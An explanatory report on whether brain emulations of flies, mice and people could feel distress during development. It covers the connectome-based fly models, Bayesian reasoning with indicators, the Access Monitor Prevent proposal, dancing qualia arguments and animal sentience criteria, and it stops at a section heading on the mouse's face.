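# Detecting distress in animal and human brain emulations during development

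## What a brain emulation is and what distress in one would mean

A brain emulation is a computer model that aims to reproduce the internal workings of a particular nervous system as well as its outputs. Many programs reproduce only outputs. For example, a language model can finish a sentence much as a person would, but its architecture is unlike a brain's. Max Schons, who led a recent survey of the field, told the Allen Institute that emulation means "replicating the very architecture that gave rise to the behavior". An emulation's fidelity is how closely its internal activity and responses match those of the nervous system it copies.

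Nobody has built a high-fidelity emulation of any animal. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* lists the minimum requirements for one: the wiring between neurons, certain other cell types and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model has all of these. Neuroscientists want such emulations so they can run experiments on diseases and drugs in a computer instead of on living tissue. But an emulation accurate enough to replace a mouse in pain research might be able to feel pain, possibly even during development, before its makers can tell whether it works properly.

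### From tissue to a running model

Builders start with preserved brain tissue. They stain it with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Those corrections took 33 person-years for FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), an explainer on the fly models. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses.

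To turn a connectome into a running simulation, modellers need an equation for each neuron and a strength for each synapse, and the map supplies only part of this. Mineault points out that it lacks the exact strength of a synapse, its delay and the electrical properties of the neurons on either side. Modellers take some of these numbers from recordings in other animals, guess others, and adjust the rest until the model's activity looks right.

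The builders next add a simulated body, a physics model through which the emulation senses and acts in a virtual environment. A body controller, software that turns neural output into movement, connects the brain to the body. The builders then run the whole system, compare it with living animals, adjust it and run it again. According to the 2026 essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, this process will take thousands of hours for a fruit fly alone.

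Each pass through the loop leaves behind a version that ran but was wrong. Inspecting the map does not reveal most of the errors, because they are in numbers the map does not contain and appear only when the whole network is active. A wrong setting also rarely stops the program. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) had to decide whether the transmitter glutamate excites or inhibits neurons in their model of the fly brain, since it can do both in flies. They chose inhibition. When they tried excitation, the model still ran, but bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding. Only a comparison with real flies could show which version was wrong. In a more complete emulation, a similar mistake could make a light touch produce an injury signal, or leave such a signal running with nothing to stop it.

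### The fly models of 2024 to 2026

The model that Shiu and colleagues built underlies much of the later work, and it is simple enough to set out in full. It contains 127,400 neurons, all identical. Each has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. Incoming spikes push the voltage up or down, and it drifts back towards rest between them. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires, resets and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. In symbols, with v for the voltage and g for the summed input:

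dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ, with g jumping by w whenever an upstream neuron fires

w = number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × W_syn

T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. The sign is positive for an excitatory upstream neuron and negative for an inhibitory one. Every value except W_syn, the effect of a single synapse, comes from the connectome, software predictions of each neuron's transmitter, or earlier fly research. Shiu and colleagues set W_syn to 0.275 millivolts for every synapse, so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made a motor neuron of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

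The model predicted most of the experimental results its makers checked it against, but it omits features that matter for detecting distress. It has no neuropeptides, no neuromodulation (the slow chemical signalling that retunes whole circuits) and no internal state such as hunger. Neurons that release dopamine or serotonin simply excite their targets. Neurons fire only when something drives them, so the network is silent without input, and the published experiments ran it for one second at a time. The model therefore has no way to sustain a lasting mood. A momentary feeling in response to bitter taste is a little harder to rule out, because the model does process bitter taste, but the processing is so simplified that it would count as a feeling only under a permissive theory of consciousness.

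In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company whose head of engineering is Shiu, gave this model a body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop with four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a handful of descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from brain to body, and passes their activity to controllers already trained to imitate real fly movements.
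4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses, and the loop starts again.

In Eon's simulated fly, one type of descending neuron sets forward speed and two others set turning. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body, and the company acknowledges that these choices are somewhat arbitrary.

Eon's chief executive nevertheless announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the body model can already walk and groom, so a script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce nearly the same video. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected the connectome of a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons, to a virtual fly body and trained the combination until it walked, according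 to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that the brain model is accurate. Shiu himself told The Transmitter that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

Eon's fly also had no ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, where circuits turn commands into leg movements. The missing wiring has since been mapped. On 3 September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the publication of a map of a male fly's complete central nervous system, including the nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, led the work in partnership with Google Research and had presented the map eleven months earlier in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system*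 (HHMI Janelia, 2025).

Within three days a software engineer, Alex Wormuth, had connected it to the video game Doom. Each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and neural activity drives the game controls. Wormuth wrote in a post reproduced by Gizmodo (2026) that damage to the player "triggers a stimulus to two PPL101 dopamine cells". That pulse works as a punishment and alters the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre, according to the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*. Wormuth also warned that he had no proof of learning and that an earlier version had failed its conditioning tests, so his project is a small public example of the faulty intermediate version. He later had the model trade bitcoin, and losses activated two neurons that process unpleasant stimuli. Other developers used Super Mario 64, Minecraft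 and the rhythm game Beat Saber, and by late September there were hundreds of demonstrations.

Mineault concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. He argues that the connectome constrains a simulation but does not determine it, because the synaptic and electrical data described above are missing. He adds that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement through the connectome. The developer of the Beat Saber fly, for example, had trained it on a single track and admitted that it makes little use of what it sees. In other projects, a flexible trained program on top of the connectome produces the behavior, so the wiring is irrelevant.

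These reasons are strong against claims of uploading. They bear less directly on consciousness, because a network that contributes little to a game might still have states of its own. A better reason to doubt consciousness is that the models contain little of a fly's physiology. Mineault mentions a Reddit user who thought people were torturing the virtual fly. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) judges the connectome unlikely to be sentient but admits to "moral queasiness". He attributes this to a lack of respect, since people who treat a copied fly as a toy may come to treat a copied cat the same way. A Hungarian news report, Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026), says that no conscious being suffers in any of these projects. It adds that someone who pitied the flies built them a virtual heaven of flowering meadows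 and fruit trees.

### How far off a mouse is

Eon's next target is the mouse. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote, in a post quoted by Futurism, that after the fly the question for the mouse becomes "one of scale, not of kind". A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly's. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that models existed only for parts of the mouse brain, such as a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about a third of one per cent of the total. The scientists it cites put full emulation of even the fly and the larval zebrafish three to eight years away.

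The estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain has fallen. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, with $7–21 billion for human proofreading alone. Asimov Press now estimates about five years and $100 million, based on a technique that swells tissue so that light microscopes can resolve it, protein labels that colour each neuron differently, and faster tracing software. These are projections, and Januszewski and Jain list only a portion of the mouse brain among their coming projects.

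Wissner-Gross's claim looks doubtful for another reason. Fly brains vary little between individuals, and their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much of the function of the mammalian cortex, as Mineault notes. Synaptic strengths, which a connectome does not record, should therefore matter more in a mouse, so the builders of a mouse emulation would have to guess more and could make more mistakes.

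### An emulated mouse on a heated plate

From here on, this report uses one imagined example. A laboratory is building an emulation of a mouse, which will live in a virtual cage. The researchers can heat a plate in the cage floor to test whether the emulation processes heat as a real mouse does. The project has three stages.

At the first stage, the emulated brain has no body, so it cannot react to heat by lifting a paw. The researchers send a heat signal directly into the sensory neurons and observe the resulting activity in the network.

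By the second stage the brain has a body, but it is badly tuned, so the mouse staggers and twitches. When the plate warms, the mouse may thrash or freeze, or it may press its foot down harder because someone has reversed a sign in the body controller.

In the third stage, the emulated mouse behaves almost normally. It explores, eats, sleeps and pulls its paws off the hot plate, but it still differs from a living mouse in ways nobody has yet found.

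### What would count as distress

When a plate heats up under a living mouse, nerve endings in the paw fire, the signal reaches the spinal cord and muscles pull the paw away. This is nociception, the detection and processing of harmful stimuli. It can occur without pain, which is the unpleasant experience that usually accompanies it in an animal that is awake. For example, a patient under general anaesthesia may still respond to an incision with a faster heartbeat.

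Fear can occur without injury. A mouse that burned its feet yesterday may be afraid when it returns to the cage today, although the plate is cold. The process and the feeling can in principle occur separately here too. Freezing and a racing heart are defensive responses, while fear in the sense that matters is the felt alarm that may accompany them. Mood lasts longer and has no particular object. After weeks of unpredictable burns, the mouse might be in a low mood hours after the last one, with nothing in the cage to threaten it.

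These feelings share valence, the felt pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. From here on, distress means any felt state of negative valence, including pain, fear and low mood, and suffering means distress serious enough to matter morally. Where mild discomfort becomes suffering is an ethical question that measurement alone cannot settle. By this definition, the punishment signal carried by the two dopamine cells in Wormuth's fly counts as distress only if something feels it.

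### Indicators and odds

Nobody can directly observe a feeling in another animal, so researchers rely on indicators, which are observable features of behaviour or neural activity that they take as evidence of distress. Two numbers describe how accurate an indicator is. Sensitivity is the share of distressed cases it flags, and specificity is the share of undistressed cases it does not flag.

Suppose, with invented figures, that mice in pain lick their paws 90% of the time and that mice not in pain do so 20% of the time. Sensitivity is then 0.9 and specificity 0.8. Licking is 4.5 times as probable if the mouse is in pain as it is if the mouse is not, and this figure, 0.9 divided by 0.2, is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule says what to do with it:

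odds of distress after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the researchers initially put the chance of pain at one in ten, the odds were 1 to 9. If the mouse licks, the odds rise to 1 to 2, a chance of one in three. If it does not lick, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.8, or one eighth, and the chance falls to about 1.4%.

The same arithmetic gives a different result for the first stage of the emulated mouse, which is a brain without a body. It cannot lick its paw whether or not it is in pain, so the absence of licking has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. An indicator's figures hold only within its calibration range, the set of brain states and conditions in which someone has checked it against known cases. For paw-licking, that range is living mice with working legs. The starting odds are also open to dispute. Under the philosopher Anders Sandberg's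 principle of assuming the most, builders would treat an emulation as though it could feel whatever its original could, which in effect sets those odds high.

### What a developer can do that a veterinarian cannot

A veterinarian examining a mouse can see its posture, hear its squeaks and take some blood, but the developer of an emulation can read the voltage of every neuron at every moment. She can also pause the run and save its state as a snapshot, then copy the emulation from that snapshot or rewind to it. She can cut a single input and leave everything else alone, which in a living animal takes surgery or drugs that have their own effects. Shiu and colleagues did something similar in the fly model when they silenced 200 neurons one at a time and recorded how each loss affected feeding.

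The developer can run an experiment on the mouse on the plate that no animal laboratory can run. She saves a snapshot just before the plate warms and starts two runs from it, one with the heat signal connected and one without. If both runs use the same random numbers, every later difference between them comes from the heat signal. She can then check how far the signal travelled, whether it faded when the plate cooled, and whether it changed anything outside the reflex.

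The comparison isolates the effects of heat, but it does not show whether the emulation feels any of them. Even with access to every variable, the developer still has to work out which ones to look at. The veterinarian can measure far less, but she knows that her patient is a mouse with an intact nervous system, the kind of animal on which researchers checked the indicators. If the heated run involves distress, the distress recurs each time the developer repeats the run from the snapshot to confirm a result.

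## Why an emulation's internal states might reveal what it feels

Suppose the developer finds that whenever the plate warms, a group of neurons in the emulated mouse fires in a pattern that neuroscientists know from living mice with burned paws. That pattern is good evidence of pain in a living mouse. The emulation reproduces it as numbers in a computer, so the match is evidence of pain only if whatever makes the pattern painful in a living mouse also exists in the computer.

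Every indicator of distress that researchers borrow from animals or people requires a link between an emulation's internal states and what it feels. If feeling depends on how the parts of a brain affect one another, an accurate emulation has what it needs to feel. But if feeling depends on living cells, or on the physical layout of the machine, the emulation may reproduce those interactions without feeling pain.

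### Access Monitor Prevent

In 2022, the philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley published the fullest proposal for using this link, which they call Access Monitor Prevent (AMP). It applies to advanced digital systems, roughly those with a serious chance of being conscious. Under AMP, builders may create such a system only if they have a way of knowing what it feels, and they must then monitor it and prevent it from suffering.

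The access comes from a functional connectedness test. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this pattern in enough detail to determine everything they would do. A digital system passes the test if a series of small steps, each preserving the organisation, could turn it into a normally functioning human. Nobody has to carry out the conversion, and the human need not exist, but the laws of nature must allow every step. Saad and Bradley use "normally functioning" to mean a conscious, rational adult whose mind is unaffected by cognitive impairment, psychiatric disorder, drugs or technological modification.

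If a system passes the test, its builders can infer its feelings from its functional states about as well as they could infer a person's. They monitor it for functional markers of suffering, which include reports, behaviour and the neural signatures that brain science has found or will find. To prevent suffering, they can shield the system from harmful stimuli or change how it processes them. They cannot just delete its pain circuits, because the remaining system would no longer be organised like a normal human and would fail the test. Stopping rules determine what to do if a marker appears during an experiment.

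AMP also assumes that people never suffer without some functional marker. This is easy to accept if the markers include brain activity that nobody has identified yet, but a monitoring program can only check for markers it was programmed to detect.

### From neurons to chips

Saad and Bradley use the dancing qualia argument to argue that a system that passes the test feels what a human feels. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the hurt of a burn. The argument comes from the philosopher Chalmers (1995), whose *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* describes a person whose experience of an apple flips between red and blue. The same argument can be made about pain, using the example of a woman who has burned her hand and is paying close attention to it.

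1. Suppose that a silicon brain with exactly her functional organisation would feel no pain.
2. Surgeons could replace her neurons with chips a tenth at a time, each chip responding to every input just as the old neuron did. Her severe pain would have to disappear over ten steps, so at least one step must make a difference large enough to notice.
3. Go to the point just before that step. Instead of removing the next tenth of her brain, the surgeons install the equivalent chips beside it as a backup. A switch decides which of the two circuits drives the rest of the brain.
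4. They flip the switch back and forth. If the supposition is right, her pain drops and returns each time.
5. Both circuits send identical signals, so nothing changes in the rest of her brain. She goes on saying that her hand hurts. She does not start or pause, and it does not occur to her that anything odd has happened.
6. A rational person would therefore miss large changes in a pain that has her full attention. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the supposition in step 1.

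The surgeons switch at most a tenth of her brain at once so that she remains the same person. If they switched half of it at once, they might create a new person each time, and a new person would have no earlier pain to compare with the present one.

Chalmers also points out that the molecules in a living brain change constantly while its neurons keep doing the same jobs. If feelings depended on these molecular details, everyone's might flicker all the time without anyone knowing.

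He concludes that any system with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious one has the same experiences. Saad and Bradley draw a narrower conclusion, which covers only systems that gradual replacement of parts could produce. It would exclude, for example, an antimatter copy of a person, since antimatter parts would annihilate ordinary ones on contact. They also infer only that the digital system's experiences, if it is conscious, are not very different from the human's.

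An emulation on an ordinary computer differs from a brain whose neurons have been replaced with chips, because a limited number of processors work through the simulated neurons in turn and store the results. Chalmers extends his series of replacements to cover this case by imagining tiny people who take over the neurons' work, with each person handling more neurons until one does all of it from written records of each neuron's state. Because this preserves the pattern of cause and effect, he thinks it also preserves the experience.

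Emulations may run much faster or slower than the brains they copy, which creates a further difficulty. A slow circuit cannot replace part of a fast brain, so the switch works only once both systems run at the same speed. Chalmers concedes this gap but thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone changed what something felt.

### Whether she would notice

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find the outcome in step 6 absurd, because introspection might well miss a real change in experience if what passes to the front of the brain is exactly the same after the switch. A commenter under his post defends Chalmers by pointing out, correctly, that Chalmers never called an unnoticed change inconceivable. Chalmers grants that it is logically possible and argues only that we have little reason to think it happens. However, his evidence that people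 notice large changes in their experience comes from people with ordinary brains, so someone who distrusts what a silicon brain says about its feelings may also distrust what a one-tenth silicon brain says.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) cites the philosopher Ned Block's charge that replacement arguments beg the question, because if consciousness depends on the material, replacing the material would change it. Seth adds that people often miss changes, as experiments on change blindness show. A blog post, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, answers both points. It says the argument doesn't beg the question, because it starts from the supposition that the material matters and the test is whether anyone can believe what follows. It also says that people in change blindness experiments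 typically weren't attending to what changed, whereas the woman in the thought experiment is attending to her hand. The post reports that Block has since changed his mind about the charge. These replies seem right to me, but the argument still rests on an intuition about an unusual case.

No experiment could replace the intuition. The woman would report constant pain whether or not her pain changed, because her report comes from her functional organisation, which the switch doesn't change. Chalmers acknowledges this, though he expects that a person who went through the switch would be convinced. Her report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, in the sense used earlier for paw-licking.

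The argument gives fair support for inferring severe pain from functional states, but rather little for inferring a mild, lasting low mood. Chalmers concedes that it does not exclude differences too slight to notice in a single step, or changes in experiences outside the person's attention. He thinks it would be odd if the material a brain is made of mattered only in those cases. But people often don't attend to low mood, and can be low for weeks before they realise it. An unnoticed change in mood is therefore much more plausible than an unnoticed change in the pain of a fresh burn.

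### Why the emulated mouse fails the test

An emulated mouse cannot pass the functional connectedness test, however accurate it becomes, because no series of steps that preserves a mouse's organisation leads to a human. Saad and Bradley mention extending the test to animals but leave that work to others.

The case could be extended by putting a mouse in the woman's place. As the surgeons flip the switch, the mouse's pain comes and goes, but it keeps licking its paw. This is strange, but less strange than the human case, because a mouse may form no judgements about its own experience that could be wrong. The only oddity would be that pain makes no difference to licking, learning or avoidance, and we already know from reflexes that some protective behaviour doesn't require pain.

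A better way is to generalise from people. If the argument succeeds for humans, what a human brain is made of makes no difference to what the person feels. Mouse neurons work in much the same way as human ones, so it would be surprising if material mattered only in mice. An accurate emulation of a mouse would then feel whatever the mouse feels. The developer would still have to find out what the mouse feels, and mice can't tell us. Saad and Bradley similarly point out that the test is no use with a human whose own experiences are inaccessible.

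The person being emulated could talk about her feelings, but an unfinished emulation does not yet share her organisation. Chalmers limits his claim to rational systems with unimpaired cognition. He excludes people who have gone blind but insist that they can see, because their belief-forming mechanisms are damaged. An emulation with wrong synaptic strengths may be damaged in comparable ways, or may enter states that no human brain has been in.

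This makes AMP hard to follow when building brain emulations, the route to digital minds that Saad and Bradley favour because an emulation copies human organisation by design. Builders get to an accurate emulation by running inaccurate ones and correcting them, but AMP, taken strictly, forbids every inaccurate version advanced enough to have a serious chance of being conscious. Saad and Bradley say that builders must use theory to establish functional connectedness before they create the system, which they call a formidable technical problem. It is harder still if, as in the fly model, a wrong setting shows up only when the network runs.

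They propose several ways to loosen the rules, mainly so that AMP permits more kinds of system. Some would also help with unfinished emulations:

- **More kinds of human.** The test could accept people with impairments, or people on drugs such as morphine and ketamine, provided that others can find out what they experience. A developer could then compare a faulty emulation with patients who have a similar fault, if there are any. She could also simulate morphine in a human emulation and rely on what people report when they take it.
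- **A looser match.** The emulation might need to share only the broad outlines of human organisation, or share it only in certain situations. An unfinished emulation needs this repair most. But if the match is loose enough, a laptop counts as connected to a human. Saad and Bradley suggest trying the dancing qualia argument on each looser standard to see whether it still convinces. They leave open how far the loosening can go.
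- **Built-in protection.** People with pain asymbolia feel pain without minding it, and builders might copy the condition. They might also compress the scale so that the worst stimulus causes only mild pain, or leave out a feature that some theories consider necessary for consciousness. One candidate is the global workspace, a system that broadcasts information across the brain. Saad and Bradley warn that removing it could backfire, since a system that stayed conscious might find its goals frustrated more often.
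- **Repeated approval.** Each approved system could serve as the starting point for a slightly altered one, for example with 1% more memory. Knowledge of what the system feels would become less certain with each round.

They also consider permitting limited suffering, for instance when the being has a worthwhile life and benefits from what it goes through. Such a rule would change what builders may do to an emulation, but would not help them tell what it feels.

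### Whether software can feel at all

All of this assumes that a computer program could have feelings. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, implies that an emulation on an ordinary computer has almost none. The theory ties consciousness to physical cause and effect in the hardware, roughly to how far a whole system constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. In an ordinary computer, each transistor directly affects only a few others, and the physical machine is much the same whether it runs an emulated mouse or a spreadsheet. A network of electronic neurons, physically wired to one another as the mouse's real ones are, might be conscious. A developer who accepts the theory should therefore look for evidence of feeling in the chips rather than in the simulated voltages.

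Saad and Bradley think an adapted dancing qualia argument counts against the theory. For example, if the surgeons gave the woman a backup circuit with the same inputs and outputs but a different internal layout, the theory seems to imply that her experience could change without her noticing. Saad and Bradley add that the theory's supporters could accept the argument by combining the theory with certain accounts of how experiences cause things. Supporters could also accept the unnoticed change, since their theory already separates what a system feels from what it does.

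Seth objects for different reasons. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He first doubts that chips could do exactly what neurons do, as the thought experiment requires. Nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use as a signal, passes straight through cell membranes, so the chips would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect the neuron from harmful by-products of its own metabolism, which makes it hard to separate a neuron's signalling from what it does to stay alive.

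Chalmers can accept this without giving up his principle. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if only neurons, glia (the brain's other main cells) and similar materials can produce the organisation that consciousness requires. The principle would then be of little use to people building emulations, because no emulation would have that organisation. A more useful reply is that modellers can add the missing detail, such as the spread of nitric oxide and the neuron's metabolism, although this takes more computing time. Whether the result is close enough depends on how much of this detail affects what the brain does, which experiments can investigate.

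Seth also argues that simulating a thing does not generally produce it: "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." A commenter on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add numbers. Both examples are correct, but they don't show whether pain is more like rain or addition. Seth says that a simulation is certain to produce consciousness only if computation is enough for consciousness, which is disputed.

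Seth suggests that good and bad feelings arise from the brain's work of regulating the body and keeping it alive. An emulation has no metabolism, although it may have simulated blood sugar and temperature. Critics reply that he has not shown why life is necessary for consciousness. The philosopher Matthias Michel, quoted in *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, observes that people also digest, fight infections and breathe under anaesthesia because they have living bodies, and none of this requires consciousness. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

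The critics' arguments are stronger than Seth's, but a gap in his case is not evidence that software feels. Expert opinion does not settle the matter either. According to the same blog post, only about a third of philosophers surveyed in 2020 accepted functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does and not on what it is made of.

This uncertainty limits what any indicator can show. Suppose a laboratory puts the chance that software can feel at 40%, then finds in its accurate mouse emulation a neural signature of pain that is never wrong in living mice. If software can feel, the emulated mouse is in pain. But the emulation would produce the same signature even if software cannot feel, because it copies the activity of a mouse in pain. The signature gives no reason to revise the 40%, so the chance that the emulated mouse is in pain is also 40%. Only a better argument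 about whether software can feel could raise that chance, however accurate the indicator.

### Assuming the most

The laboratory has to decide how to treat its mouse long before anyone resolves these disputes. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) accepts that the moral status of animal emulations is uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with the original animal. Under his principle of assuming the most, builders should assume that an emulation has the same mental properties as the original unless there is evidence against it. They may build a system before they can establish what it feels, which AMP prohibits, but they must justify treating it any worse than the animal.

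For the mouse on the plate, this means the researchers need as good a reason to turn on the heat as they would with a living mouse. They should use as few exposures as possible and give a simulated painkiller where it would not spoil the result. Because the principle does not require the emulation to be accurate, it applies even to the brain without a body.

The case for caution is that wrongly assuming an emulation feels nothing could lead researchers to burn a feeling animal hundreds of times from the same snapshot, while being kind to a program that feels nothing wastes some time and data. Caution can also cause harm if it delays an emulation that would have spared living mice. That is a reason to weigh the delay, but not to assume that the emulation feels nothing.

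The principle is less clear for systems that don't copy a particular individual. CyberChild, an infant simulated by the scientist Rodney Cotterill, had many brain regions with only 21 neurons in each, and there was no individual child to compare it with. It can also be hard to tell what counts as evidence against feeling. The fly model's lack of neuromodulation counts against lasting moods, but the same kind of omission in a nearly finished mouse emulation could point either way, because the missing circuit might normally produce pain or reduce it.

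The principle therefore gives the laboratory a workable default for treating an emulation, but it helps much less with detecting distress. An emulation that can feel whatever a mouse can feel might be content, asleep or in agony at a given moment, and the developer needs indicators to tell which. Each indicator carries over from living mice only if the emulation has working versions of the parts that produce it. For paw withdrawal, these include the body controller.

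## Pain behaviour in a simulated body

A living mouse that steps on a hot plate jerks its paw away. It may then lick the paw or hold it off the floor, and if the pain lasts, its facial expression changes. The next day it may avoid that part of the cage. Injured rats will even seek out a painkiller. An emulated mouse with a simulated body could do all of this. Behaviours that require more of the brain are better evidence of pain, because even a severed limb can produce the simplest ones.

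### Eight criteria for animals

Researchers who study pain in unfamiliar animals often use a checklist from Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*. The review drew on over 300 studies of octopuses, crabs and their relatives, and it led Britain to include these animals in its 2022 animal sentience law. It asks whether an animal meets eight criteria:

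1. It has nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, or chemicals in its own nervous system, change its responses to harm in a way that fits reduced pain.
5. It trades off harm against reward.
6. It protects an injured place flexibly, for example by rubbing or guarding it.
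7. It learns to associate harm with neutral events, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
8. When injured, it shows that it values a painkiller. It may give itself doses, prefer a place where it can get them, or put them ahead of food.

High confidence that an animal meets seven or eight of the criteria counts as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong evidence, and three or four as substantial evidence. Laboratory rats meet all eight, and jellyfish meet none convincingly. Birch and colleagues do not consider any single criterion proof of sentience, but they find the eighth compelling on its own and the first weak.

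These grades do not transfer to emulations. An emulation built from a good map of a mouse meets the first three criteria because its builders copied the relevant parts, so its grade would be "substantial evidence" before it was ever run. The criteria also assess whether a kind of animal can feel at all, whereas the developer wants to know whether her emulation is in pain now. The last five are more useful to her because she can test for each one in a particular run.

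### Real flies and emulated ones

By this scheme, the evidence for pain in real flies is strong. *Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) applied the criteria to six orders of insects and found that adult flies and cockroaches meet six of the eight. It found no good evidence that any insect fails any of the criteria. Most gaps exist because few people have done the experiments. Bees, for example, have since gone from meeting four criteria to meeting five because of one study of grooming.

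Sometimes an animal fails to meet a criterion because it really lacks the feature in question. In the comments under Barrett, Chittka and colleagues' *Short research summary*, Meghan Barrett, who co-wrote the review, cites a finding that the nematode *C. elegans* fails the second criterion. She trusts the finding because biologists have mapped all 302 of the worm's neurons. A connectome can therefore provide evidence against pain as well as for it.

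Shiu and colleagues' fly model does much worse on these criteria than a real fly. It has no hunger, and its synapses do not change with experience, so it cannot meet the fifth or seventh criterion. These failures are not evidence about real flies or about what a fuller model would do.

### Withdrawal and oversensitivity

Birch and colleagues point out that when someone touches a hot stove, the hand starts to move before the pain begins, so the pain cannot have caused the movement. Severed octopus arms pull away from pinches and acid but not from a gentle touch. If an emulated mouse withdraws its paw, the developer learns little more than that its nociceptors connect to working motor circuits.

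*Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia* (Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes, 2026) describes earlier work on flies that had lost a leg. For weeks afterwards, these flies tried to escape from heat of 38°C, which had not bothered them before. Decapitated flies with an intact nerve cord could not complete the escape, so a complete escape requires more of the nervous system than the nerve cord. The flies became oversensitive because the injury killed inhibitory neurons in the nerve cord. An emulation with fixed wiring cannot change in this way, so its failure to react to mild heat after a simulated injury is not evidence that the injury is painless.

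Vorjans and colleagues looked for the same effect in black garden ants. Twenty minutes after having one foot burned, 43% of the ants limped, compared with 3% of the controls. Four days later, ants that had lost a foot sped up on a warming plate at 36°C, compared with 38°C for uninjured ants. Burned ants sped up only at 40°C, which suggests that they were less sensitive than the controls, but the share of time they spent moving rose at a lower temperature than in the controls, which suggests the opposite. Perhaps a burned foot makes it hard to walk fast. Limping in a simulated body is similarly ambiguous, because a badly modelled joint could also cause it.

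Stillness can also mislead, because an animal that does not react may be actively suppressing its reaction. Kondakath, Messinger and colleagues (2025), in *Caterpillars suppress nocifensive behaviours during the quiescent 'sphinx' state*, found that hornworm caterpillars respond less to harmful stimuli while they hold a certain curled posture, and that they cannot enter this posture without part of the brain.

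### Tending the injured place

Mice lick a painful paw long after they have pulled it away. In *Formalin injection causes a coordinated spinal cord CO/NO-cGMP signaling system response*, researchers injected an irritant into the paws of mice. The mice licked the injected paw for about 65 seconds in the first five minutes and, after a lull, for about another 179 seconds between the tenth and fortieth minutes. Morphine given beforehand almost eliminated the licking.

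In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) tested the old claim that insects ignore their injuries. They touched one of each bee's antennae with a probe that was either unheated or at 65°C. In the first two minutes, bees touched with the hot probe groomed that antenna for 6.7 seconds on average and the other for 0.8, compared with 1.2 and 0.6 seconds for bees touched with the unheated probe. Over the full 25 minutes, however, bees groomed the touched antenna more than the other whether or not the probe had been hot, so the effect of the heat was brief.

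Thomas White's group at the University of Sydney ran a similar test in *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, published in May 2026. The scorers did not know which treatment each cricket had received. According to Newser's *Crickets show pain response*, crickets groomed a heated antenna at twice the rate in the control conditions and for about four times as long. The group argues that crickets now meet five of the eight criteria.

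Tending a wound usually involves the brain, but perhaps not always. In old experiments, frogs and dogs with severed spinal cords moved their legs roughly towards a painful spot. Gibbons and colleagues object that these movements were not aimed precisely and the experiments lacked measurements and controls.

A developer can test whether an emulation directs its licking at the harmed spot by starting two copies from the same snapshot and sending an identical heat signal to the left hind paw of one and the right hind paw of the other. If each copy licks the paw that received the signal, the emulation keeps track of where on its body the harm occurred. This result rules out a general increase in grooming, but the emulation could still locate the harm without feeling pain.

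### The mouse's face

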